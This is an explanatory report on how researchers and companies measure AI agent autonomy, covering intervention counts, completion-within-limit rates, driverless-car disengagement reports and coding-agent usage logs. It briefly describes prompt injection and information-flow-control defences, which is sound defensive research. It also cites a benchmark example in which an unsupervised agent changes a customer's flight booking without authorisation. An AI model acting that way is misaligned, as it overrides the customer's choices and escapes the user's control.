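# Measuring How Autonomously AI Agents Complete Multi-Step Tasks

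## What it means for an AI agent to work autonomously

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages, to pursue a goal. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent can search a company's files, run a program, read the resulting error, change the code and run it again, continuing for minutes or hours before it reports to anyone. People stay involved in this work to very different degrees. Some approve every command, while others hand over the job and come back for the result.

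Autonomy, loosely, is the degree to which an agent works without human help. Companies measure it to decide which jobs to give agents and how closely to supervise them, and researchers measure it to track AI progress. Their figures often differ, partly because "autonomy" covers several properties that can change independently, and partly because what counts as a step or a turn varies by product.

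### Agents and scaffolds

There is no generally accepted definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Both definitions include independence, which makes it awkward to ask how independent a given agent is, because a system that had to check every action with its user would arguably not be an agent at all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's agents, avoids this problem by defining an agent simply as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Under this definition, a system is still an agent however closely a person supervises it.

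A model produces text, which may include a request to open a file or run a command, but other software has to carry out the request and return the result. That software, called the scaffold, gives the model its tools and runs the loop in which the model acts. Many developers call it a harness, and some use the two words for different parts. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that the model works from, and "harness" for the software that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. The difference matters little for measurement, so "scaffold" can refer to both.

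An agent's autonomy depends on its scaffold as well as its model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the two working together. If the same model runs in a scaffold that requires approval for each command and then in one that does not, people will step in far less often the second time.

### Steps, turns and sessions

An example in Anthropic's developer documentation shows the loop. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file of a program. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It opens the program file and the test file, edits the program, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the agent reports this to the user in a one-line message.

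The length of this job can be correctly counted in three ways. The agent made five tool calls (requests to use a tool). It went through the loop four times, because it opened both files in one pass, made the edit and ran the tests a second time in another, and wrote its message in the last. The user sent one request and got one answer, which counts as one exchange.

A step is one logged unit of work in a task, such as a tool call or an edit, and whoever keeps the log chooses its size. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's raw actions into steps that each serve a goal, so a run of mouse clicks becomes "adjust title fonts and sizes". The paper groups them because a raw count of actions depends heavily on which actions an agent has available and how it does the job. For example, one agent may click through a menu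 in six actions while another makes the same change with a single command. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) proposes having independent reviewers split each task into steps using a standard rubric. Neither method finds a natural unit, so any figure based on steps needs to be reported with the rule used to define them.

"Turn" has two meanings in current use. In Anthropic's documentation, a turn is one pass through the loop, and GitHub's *The agent loop* likewise ties it to a single call to the model. By this definition, the test-fixing job took four turns. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026), which describes the software behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, uses a broader definition, in which a turn begins when the user submits a request and ends when the agent has finished its output for that request. Anthropic's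 usage study also uses the broader definition, timing each turn from when the agent starts until it finishes, it stops to ask a question, or the user interrupts it.

The wider sense of "turn" suits the study of autonomy better because such a turn starts and ends where a person comes back into the work. In this sense, a turn is the agent's work from one human message until the agent stops or someone stops it. A long turn is not always unattended, because when Codex needs permission for an action, the turn pauses until the user allows or denies it, and then the same turn continues.

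A session consists of all the turns in an exchange between a user and an agent. Chen calls this a "thread", which the user can leave and resume later with its history intact.

### Interventions

An intervention is any human act that the agent needs or receives during a task: an approval, an answer, a correction or a takeover. AlShikh and colleagues log three types, in which the agent asks for information, a person fixes the agent's mistake, or the process requires someone's authorisation.

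Corrections, approvals and answers to an agent's questions should be kept apart because they have different causes. A correction is evidence that the agent got something wrong, while an approval may show only that somebody set a rule requiring it. An answer may or may not reflect a failing in the agent. If the user forgot to name the database, a good agent ought to ask, and one that guessed would need less help but might do worse work. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) lowers its five-point autonomy score only for unnecessary steering by the user, not for essential questions whose answers the agent could not have known in advance.

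One human intervention can also replace an unknown number of later ones. For example, the approval prompt in Codex lets a user answer yes, no, or yes and don't ask again for commands that begin the same way.

### Capability, permission and practice

People use "autonomy" to mean what an agent can finish without help, what its users allow it to do without help, or what it does without help in practice.

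Wang and colleagues treat autonomy as a capability. They measure a task's complexity by its number of steps and define autonomy as the highest complexity at which the agent's success rate still reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 80%, an agent that succeeds on 85% of five-step tasks, but on fewer than 80% of tasks at every greater length, has an autonomy of five. The definition doesn't cover whether a user would let the agent attempt a five-step task alone.

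Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Developers therefore choose an agent's level of autonomy, and they can choose different levels for the same model with the same tools on the same computer. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from the range of an agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision has less power to act, but more autonomy, than an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback.

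Permission also depends on the setting. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a system that can run by itself in a warehouse but is not automatically entitled to the same freedom in a care home, even though its abilities are the same.

In software, permission mostly takes the form of settings. Anthropic's documentation describes one list of tools the agent may use without asking, another of tools it may not use, and a general mode that governs the rest. If the scaffold refuses a tool call, the agent receives the refusal as its result and typically tries another way or reports that it cannot proceed. Because rules like these are written in code, an inspector can read them without running the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring agents by inspecting their code, which avoids the cost and risk of a live test. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection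 as a cheap preliminary check, but object that it misses how users and agents interact during the work.

Autonomy in practice refers to those dealings. Anthropic's usage study treats autonomy as the result of the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the product's design in a given deployment, and not as a fixed property of the model. An agent with every permission may still stop to ask, so its autonomy in practice can be lower than what it is permitted. Many definitions don't separate the two. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, describes low autonomy as pausing for approval at frequent checkpoints, which fits both an agent whose user insists on the pauses and one that pauses of its own accord. Autonomy in practice can also be lower than the model's capability would allow. Anthropic's researchers compared their usage records from late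 2025 and early 2026 with outside tests and concluded that people were giving agents less latitude than the models could handle, although they warn that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

Two cases show how much the three properties can differ within one agent. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that performs well on every benchmark but must consult its user before each action. Its capability is high and its permission is low, and its log will be full of approvals, none of which shows that it needed help. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a less restricted case, ExxonMobil's system of agents for repairing gaps in drilling data. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", the system can locate a gap, search the job logs for the cause and start a repair job. A person still approves consequential actions, because an unchecked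 repair job can corrupt downstream systems. If ExxonMobil let the system only recommend repairs and had people carry them out, the company's assessment of what the system can do would not change. Zheng and colleagues regard the difference between capability and permission as a deliberate choice, not a deficiency in the system.

An agent can have full permission and work with complete independence, yet be incapable of the task. Suppose a firm gives a weak agent a year of invoices to total by month, with full access to the files and no instruction to check in. Early on, the agent mistakes days for months in the dates, and every later step builds on that mistake. Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors compound in this way when no user intervenes. The agent asks no questions and delivers a table of wrong totals. Counting only interventions would rank it above an agent that had to keep asking.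 One safeguard is to count interventions only on tasks that the agent completes successfully, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does. The same weak agent might still do well alone on a simple, well-defined task.

### One job, four kinds of measure

An invented job gives the different measures something common to work on. An agent fixes a fault in a company's reporting software, and one person oversees it. The record of the job looks like this:

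| What happened | Amount | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the log | 50 | 47 by the agent, 3 by the person |
| The person's own steps | 3 | Choosing between two fixes, editing a settings file, putting the fix into service |
| Approvals | 4 | Actions by the agent that the person allowed |
| Answers | 2 | Replies to the agent's questions |
| Interruptions | 1 | The person stopped the agent mid-work |
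| Consequential decisions | 8 | The company's rules required approval on 4 of them |
| Agent's working time | 40 minutes | 18 minutes at the longest stretch |
| Human time | 5 hours | What a skilled contractor would need for the whole job |

The 50 steps do not include the approvals, answers or interruption. A consequential decision is one where a wrong choice would cause significant harm or be hard to undo. The four approvals in the table are the ones the rules required.

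The 40 minutes and the 5 hours are easy to confuse. The 40 minutes are how long the agent ran, which depends partly on the speed of the model and of the user's computer. The 5 hours are how long a skilled person takes to complete a task, which indicates how difficult it is. Anthropic makes the same distinction between the running times in its own study and the human times in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

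Each of the four main families of measure would use a different part of this record. A count of human interventions would include the approvals, the answers, the interruption and, depending on its rules, the person's own three steps. A contribution ratio is the share of a task's steps, time or output that comes from the agent, and the simplest version here would be calculated from the split of the 50 steps. Both measures describe practice. A level of autonomy mostly reflects permission. It is a rank on an ordered scale of how agent and user divide control, so it would depend on who controlled the eight consequential decisions.

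A time horizon is how long a task can take a human and still be one the agent is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. It measures capability, and calculating it would use only the 5 hours from the record and whether the agent succeeded or failed without help. The agent would therefore have to repeat the job unaided, then do many other jobs of different lengths.

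## Counting human interventions

The simplest way to measure an agent's autonomy in practice is to count how often people step in while it works, which requires only a log of the job. A lower figure may indicate a more independent agent, but evaluators must decide which human actions to count and what to divide the total by, and those decisions can change the figure as much as an improvement in the agent would.

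### Which acts qualify

The example job, the repair of a company's reporting software, involved four approvals, two answers, one interruption and three steps that a person did by hand. The total of ten interventions is the better guide to how often the job took up somebody's attention. Since the rules required the approvals in any case, the other six interventions are a better guide to how much help the agent needed.

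Published definitions of an intervention don't always specify whether routine approvals count. For example, *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of AI-assisted work on financial software, counts an intervention when a person must steer, correct or guide the work.

It can also be hard to tell where one intervention ends and the next begins. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people who share web tasks with an agent, counts each unbroken stretch of human control as one intervention, however many actions the person takes. If the person in the example edited the settings file and put the fix into service straight afterwards, those two steps would count as one intervention, and the choice between the two fixes would count as another. The answers and approvals would not count, because the person doesn't take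 control when giving them. A log may also record one act twice. If the agent had asked which fix to use, the person's choice could appear both as an answer and as a human step.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-Bench*, a benchmark for agents that work with people, sort interventions by what they affect:

- Clarification supplies missing or ambiguous information before the agent commits to a plan or action.
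- Feedback corrects or refines something the agent has produced, such as a plan or a partial result.
- Control approves, vetoes, overrides or takes over an action.

In the example, the two answers count as clarification and the four approvals count as control. The interruption could be feedback or control, depending on whether the person corrected the agent's plan or only stopped an action.

### Who starts an intervention

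Wu and colleagues also record whether the agent or the person started each intervention. For approvals, it helps to add a third category for those required by a rule. In the example, the agent started two interventions by asking questions, the person started one by interrupting, and the company's rules required four. The record doesn't show who started the three steps done by hand. The agent may have handed over the settings file because it had no access, or the person may have thought it quicker to edit the file alone.

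When the agent itself asks for help, the number of interventions depends on how readily its developers have set it to ask. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, describes a method in which a robot requests help when its model's uncertainty about what to do exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the robot ask more often without changing its skill. The survey therefore recommends that researchers publish details of how requests are triggered along with the intervention figures.

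### What to divide the count by

A raw total is hard to compare across jobs of different sizes, so most published figures are rates. The same record can produce very different ones:

| Acts counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (without approvals) | The job | 6 per job |
| 6 (without approvals) | 40 minutes of agent working time | 9 per hour |
| 10 (with approvals) | The job | 10 per job |
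| 10 (with approvals) | 40 minutes of agent working time | 15 per hour |
| 10 (with approvals) | 5 hours of human time | 2 per hour |
| 4 (required approvals only) | 8 consequential decisions | 0.5 per decision |

Dividing interventions by working time makes fast agents look worse. If a faster model finished the same job in 20 minutes with the same ten interventions, its rate would double to 30 per hour. Dividing by human time avoids this problem. Rates per session are also hard to compare, because one session may contain a single question and another a whole day's work. Dividing by steps comes closer to measuring the agent's share of the work, as the Autonomy Index does.

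The financial-software study shows with real data how much the choice of divisor can matter. People intervened 2.9 times per request on average, with a median of 2, so some requests needed far more help than most. Requests averaged 3 interventions on a pricing platform and 2.6 on a platform for negotiating deals, or 13% fewer. But the deal platform's requests took more passes through the workflow, 9.4 on average against 6.7. Dividing average interventions by average passes gives about 0.45 interventions per pass for the pricing platform and 0.28 for the deal platform, or 38% fewer.

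Evaluators can also measure how long interventions last. The robotics survey defines an intervention rate as the fraction of time steps in which an intervention is active, averaged over all runs, so one long takeover counts more than several brief ones.

Two other rates have formal definitions that apply readily to software agents. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, define the consultation rate as

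consultation rate = tasks requiring consultation ÷ all tasks

A consultation is a request by the agent for knowledge, preferences, validation or approval, after which the agent remains responsible for the task. Handing the agent a task (delegation) and planning or doing it jointly (collaboration) do not count as consultation. A "task" is an item on the agent's own to-do list, usually much smaller than a whole job. The consultation rate is the share of these tasks in which the agent consults a person at least once. Suppose the agent in the example split the repair into ten tasks, and its two questions and four approval requests fell within four of them. The consultation rate would be 40%. If all six had fallen within one task, the rate would be 10%, although the agent consulted the person just as often.

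Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of agents for chemistry, propose a rate based on decisions:

mandatory intervention rate = N_gate ÷ N_decision

N_decision is the number of consequential decisions in the work, and N_gate is the number of mandatory gates, meaning interventions without which the ordinary work cannot continue. If a person has to check a laboratory protocol before the instruments run, that is a gate. Monitoring, later inspection, emergency stops and the setting of initial constraints are not gates. The example has four required approvals and eight consequential decisions, so its rate, N_gate/N_decision, is 4/8, or 50%. A person who watched every action but didn't have to approve any would add nothing to the rate. The rate is therefore closer to a measure of what the agent is allowed to do without approval than of how people supervise it in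 practice, and the company could halve it by changing its approval rules.

### Success within a limit on interventions

A low intervention count means little if the agent failed the task, so *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* combines the count with success. One of its measures is total human load, the sum of interventions over the tasks the agent completes successfully. The other is task completion rate, written TCR@k, which is the share of all tasks the agent completes with at most k interventions each. TCR@0 covers only tasks completed without intervention, and TCR with no limit is the ordinary success rate.

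Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, and the only interventions are approvals:

| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Completed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The agent completed A, B and C without help, so TCR@0 is 3/10, or 30%. Allowing up to two interventions adds D, E and F, so TCR@2 is 60%. With no limit, G and H also count, and the rate is 80%. The total human load is 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 = 15.

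Task I had no interventions but does not count towards TCR@0, because the agent failed it. Task H accounts for almost half of the total load, which is a reason to report TCR@k as well as the total. The consultation rate for these ten tasks is 60%, and it would still be 60% if H had needed one approval instead of seven.

The paper introduces these measures to evaluate defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in an email, file or web page it will read. A common safeguard is to make a person approve every consequential action. The paper studies an alternative called information-flow control, which labels data by whether it is trustworthy and who may see it, and tracks which data could have influenced each action. The agent then needs approval only for actions that fail a check against the security rules.

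The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work, and ran each experiment five times. "Basic" needs approval for every consequential action. "Basic-IFC" is the same agent with information-flow control. FIDES also hides untrusted data from the model that makes the plan, unless the model asks to see it. Prudentia, the paper's own design, goes further by telling the model what the security rules are, so that it can plan a route that needs fewer approvals. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the model, the average results were:

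| Agent | TCR, no limit | TCR@0 | Total human load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic-IFC | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Basic and Basic-IFC complete the same share of tasks and differ only in when they must ask for approval. The fall in load from 52.0 to 40.4 therefore reflects a better approval rule, not a more capable agent. FIDES has about the same load as Basic-IFC but completes many more tasks alone, because its approvals are concentrated in fewer tasks.

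Prudentia's lead depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, FIDES had a TCR@0 of 50.3% against Prudentia's 42.5%, and a load of 7.8 against 23.8. FIDES's load was low partly because it completed fewer tasks. Its unlimited completion rate was 56.3%, compared with 72.2% for Basic. Failed tasks add nothing to the load, so an agent that failed every task would have the best possible load, zero.

On WASP, a second benchmark that tests agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit websites, Prudentia needed no approvals, while Basic needed an average of between 1 and 3.65 per task, depending on the model and site. The tasks suited Prudentia well because they consisted of posting a comment or upvoting a post, which the agent could do without reading untrusted text.

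In these experiments, the researchers counted the actions that would have needed a person's approval, but no person actually approved them. They assumed that approval would have been granted on tasks that ended in success. The results therefore show how often the software would need approval, but not how people would respond. The counts also include only approvals needed for security. A company might still want someone to check for ordinary mistakes, which information-flow control does not prevent.

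### Disengagement reports for driverless cars

California's regulators tried a similar measure for driverless cars years before AI agents were common. Companies testing the cars on public roads had to report each year how many miles they drove in autonomous mode, how often that mode had to be disengaged, and why. The press ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement. According to Claims Journal (2020), this was the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

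The rankings were misleading partly because companies did not all count the same events. The rules defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode after the technology failed, or when the test driver had to take immediate control for safety. Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up* (2018) pointed out that companies had considerable leeway in interpreting these terms, so one might report an event that another left out. The 2020 data were the first in which the state published whether the driver or the system started each disengagement, according to The Robot Report.

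The miles were not comparable either. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*. He said a company could improve its figure by driving easy motorway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, reported an average of 28,520 miles between disengagements for all of 2020 and more than 60,000 for the second half. Those averages alone can't show how much of the improvement came from better software rather than easier driving.

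California no longer requires disengagement reports under rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV said that disengagement reporting did not provide meaningful safety insights. It described the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. That is broader than the wording of the definition, which suggests it had become unclear which deactivations counted.

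Companies must instead report total miles, system failures that made a test driver take over, hard braking during testing, and "immobilisations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it, in person or remotely. For each immobilisation, they must report its length in minutes and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. Some of the new provisions take effect in stages, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

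### Why a low count can mislead

A company can lower its count by giving its agents easier jobs, much as easy motorway miles lower the count for self-driving cars. Even on identical jobs, a low count may be due to the supervisor rather than the agent. If the person in the example had missed the problem that led to the interruption, the count excluding approvals would have been five instead of six, and the work might have been worse.

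Counting approvals has the opposite problem, because the count stays high even when people pay less attention. The prompt-injection paper warns of "confirmation fatigue", in which people who get frequent requests start approving them without careful thought. Logs record careful and careless approvals as the same event.

An agent can also have a low intervention count because it fails to ask when it should. Wu and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights on the following day. An agent working with no human involvement never asks about the cabin, keeps the original business-class seats and changes the booking without authorisation. When the agent and the person work as equal partners, the agent asks, learns that the customer wants economy and gets the booking right. A third run, in which the person leads and the agent assists, also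 succeeds, but with more interventions and 50% more turns than the partnership.

Trumpler and colleagues tested whether greater independence goes with better results. They had AI agents play the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each try to keep down the costs of stock and unfilled orders. In 240 runs, they varied the instructions for one company's agent, from leaving every decision to the user to never consulting the user. They calculated an autonomy score from how often the agent consulted the user and the share of tasks it created for itself. Higher scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor but higher costs for the retailer, with no statistically significant relationship for the factory or wholesaler.

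The test is seriously limited, however, because the simulated user approved every request and contributed nothing else, so consulting it could not improve a decision. A knowledgeable user might have made consultation look much better. The experiment does not support the idea that fewer consultations mean better work, but it can't show how much good advice would have helped.

Finally, a count gives every intervention the same weight. Suppose an agent must carry out ten items from a to-do list that arrived by email. It can request approval for each action, or it can ask the user once to vouch for the email, as Prudentia can. Vouching reduces the count from ten to one, but if the email is malicious, that one decision lets through all ten actions.

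Decisions about the direction of the work raise the same difficulty. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI model for research and engineering, analyses 769 task records from 56 people who used agents in the project. Agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. A researcher might choose a method in one short message that determines days of the agent's work, yet that message would count the same as one telling the agent where to find a file.

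### Making the count more informative

The most useful addition to an intervention count is the success rate on the same tasks, preferably broken down by task length or difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for the company's own researchers. It uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at their tasks, and groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group still involved at least one intervention, which success rates alone would not show. The figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, and an intervention during a successful task does not prove that the agent would have failed without it.

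Recording who started each intervention, and why, lets evaluators distinguish changes in the agent from changes in the rules. If a company stops requiring approval for minor edits, its total will fall even if the number of corrections stays the same. California made a similar distinction when it replaced reports of all disengagements with reports of takeovers caused by system failures. Interventions also differ in importance, and California's questions about immobilised cars suggest recording the burden each one imposed and what was at stake. For an agent, that could mean noting the minutes of human time spent and whether the action could be undone.

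Interventions that were needed but never made do not appear in even a detailed log. Finding them requires checking a sample of finished work, including jobs in which nobody stepped in. This check distinguishes an agent that got everything right without asking questions from one that made a mistake it should have asked about, such as booking the wrong cabin.

The most direct way to find out how much interventions matter is to run the same tasks with and without them. Wu and colleagues did so with five models in six domains, including airline bookings, coding and bargaining. In the best cases, working with a human as an equal partner rescued 65.4% of the tasks that agents had failed alone and raised task scores by 36.7 points. Giving the human more authority than that brought smaller additional benefits and sometimes made results worse. For the reporting-software job, such a comparison would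 mean giving the agent the same fault again, with nobody to answer its two questions, stop it or edit the settings file, and seeing whether the repair still worked.

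## Interventions and run length in everyday use

Researchers can measure how much an agent needs human help by running the same tasks with and without it, but they need the logs of agent products to measure how much help people give agents in ordinary work. Anthropic's February 2026 usage study used such logs to measure how long its AI model, Claude, works before stopping, how often people approve or interrupt its actions, and how independently it appears to act.

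### Whole sessions and isolated tool calls

One of the study's two data sources is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because Anthropic runs the product, it can follow a whole session and see when each turn starts, when it ends and who ended it. But Claude Code is only one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software.

The other source is the public API, the interface through which other companies' software calls Claude. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. The researchers therefore took a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls and had Claude classify each one from the instructions and conversation that came before it.

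The API sample can show what agents do in different industries, but not how long they run or how often anyone stops them. It gives more weight to jobs that need many tool calls, so an agent that makes 200 edits counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single email. It also doesn't show whether a person checks the result later in the customer's own software, or whether an action was real. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests.

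### How long agents run

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests that it fell partly because the total number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

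Studies of other data also find many short turns and a few very long ones. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions, most of them with Claude Code, that open-source developers agreed to make public. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.5 million sessions with another coding agent, GitHub Copilot, from one week in June 2026.

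| Study | Product | Median turn | Longer turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code | About 45 seconds | 99.9th percentile: over 45 minutes at its peak |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code, public projects | About 20 seconds | 99.9th percentile: 55 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | 63 seconds | 90th percentile: 6.5 minutes |

The mean length of a Copilot turn was 396 seconds, more than six times the median and longer than about 90% of all turns, so the choice of average greatly affects the reported turn length.

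Turn length is a poor proxy for autonomy even with the right average. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and so does an agent that splits a job among several subagents working at once. Anthropic offers a fast mode that makes the same model produce output 2.5 times as quickly. It would cut a 40-minute turn spent entirely on producing output to 16 minutes, although the agent would be just as independent. Harder tasks make turns longer. The logs record only the combined effect of these changes and any change in who uses the product.

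A long turn can also result from repeated failures. In about 9% of Copilot turns, failed tool calls led to a series of retries. These turns had a median of 36 model calls, compared with 9 in turns that the agent spent mostly reading code. Liu and colleagues attribute only the first model call in each turn to the user, so they count 87% of all calls as initiated by the agent. Retries therefore raise this percentage as well as the length of the turn.

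Total running time per day is a different measure from the length of a single run. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile, employees ran about 71 hours of turns per day, which is possible because the total includes the time of every agent working in parallel. Ten agents running for seven hours each would produce roughly that total, and so would hundreds of short turns. OpenAI's staff are also unusual users, with no limits on how much AI they use. Outside the company, roughly two-thirds of Codex users never had two agents running at once during the week studied.

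### Approvals and interruptions

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any action by hand (full auto-approval) in about 20% of sessions. Those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

These trends are consistent because approval prompts and interruptions are two to stop the same mistake. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and rarely needs to interrupt. If the agent acts without asking, interrupting is the only way to stop it mid-turn. In the reporting-software job, the person allowed four actions and interrupted once. Without the approval prompts, the number of interventions would fall by four, but the person would have to watch for bad actions instead of waiting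 to be asked. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but in a different way.

Both trends have other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The auto-approval figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to use auto-approval from the start.

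Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than a mistake. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% of cases the user had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. Baumann and colleagues found that nearly 15% of interrupted turns ended just after the agent had finished a plan and before it began carrying it out, so users were often redirecting the agent before it had edited any code.

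Counting interruptions also misses most of the corrections people make. In the same data, users interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code turns but pushed back after about 46%, by correcting the result, rejecting it or reporting that it didn't work. The 46% is rough because an AI model labelled the messages and matched human judgements of whether a message was pushback only 79% of the time. The sample is also unusual, since about 16% of sessions come from the company whose tool collects the logs, and sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely are missing. Even so, counting only interruptions would make these agents look far more independent than they were.

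The two studies differ on whether Claude or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Their example of a question is a call to a tool for asking the user questions. If they counted only such calls, they missed questions Claude asked at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic's classification includes stops to offer a choice between approaches, which account for 35% of the reasons Claude stopped.

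### When the default changes

Auto-approval rates depend on a product's default settings as well as its users' trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Auto mode lets Claude make these decisions itself, while safeguards check actions before they run. Anthropic introduced it in March and made it the default on most plans in August 2026.

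Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* justifies the change partly by the finding that users approved 97% of permission prompts. It argues that manual review can become a habit, but acknowledges that most of the commands were probably safe. Showing people a command they ought to refuse is a better test of whether they are paying attention. The software developer Simon Willison describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which Anthropic replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

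The new default makes the February figures hard to compare with later ones. Users once had to choose to let Claude run without asking, but now they get something similar by default. If auto-approval rises in the next set of logs, that wouldn't necessarily mean people trust the agent more.

### Human involvement and the autonomy score

Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of the API tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users, who allow agents more freedom, but Anthropic can't check this because it doesn't know how experienced its API customers' users are.

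"Involvement" here is much broader than intervention and does not mean that a person approved the action. The measured level of involvement is also an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't taking part. For example, a conversation might contain a user's message only because the agent was moderating that message. When Claude classified an action as having nobody involved, Anthropic's researchers found that it was nearly always right.

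Claude also gave each tool call an autonomy score from 1 to 10. A low score means that the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means that it appears to be operating independently. The researchers did not write criteria for each point on the scale and relied on Claude's general judgement of the context. They then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores, and did the same for a separate 1 to 10 score for risk:

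| Type of action | Average autonomy | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks of a system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Automatic meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Meeting reminders score well above software fixes because the scale measures how little the agent depends on instructions, not how difficult the work is. A simple program that sends reminders on a schedule would presumably score highly too. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, so an average of 8 does not mean twice as much autonomy as an average of 4.

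### Who makes the decisions

A person can specify every detail of the work and then leave an agent alone for an hour, or interrupt it constantly while letting it choose the whole approach. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to capture this difference by examining who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

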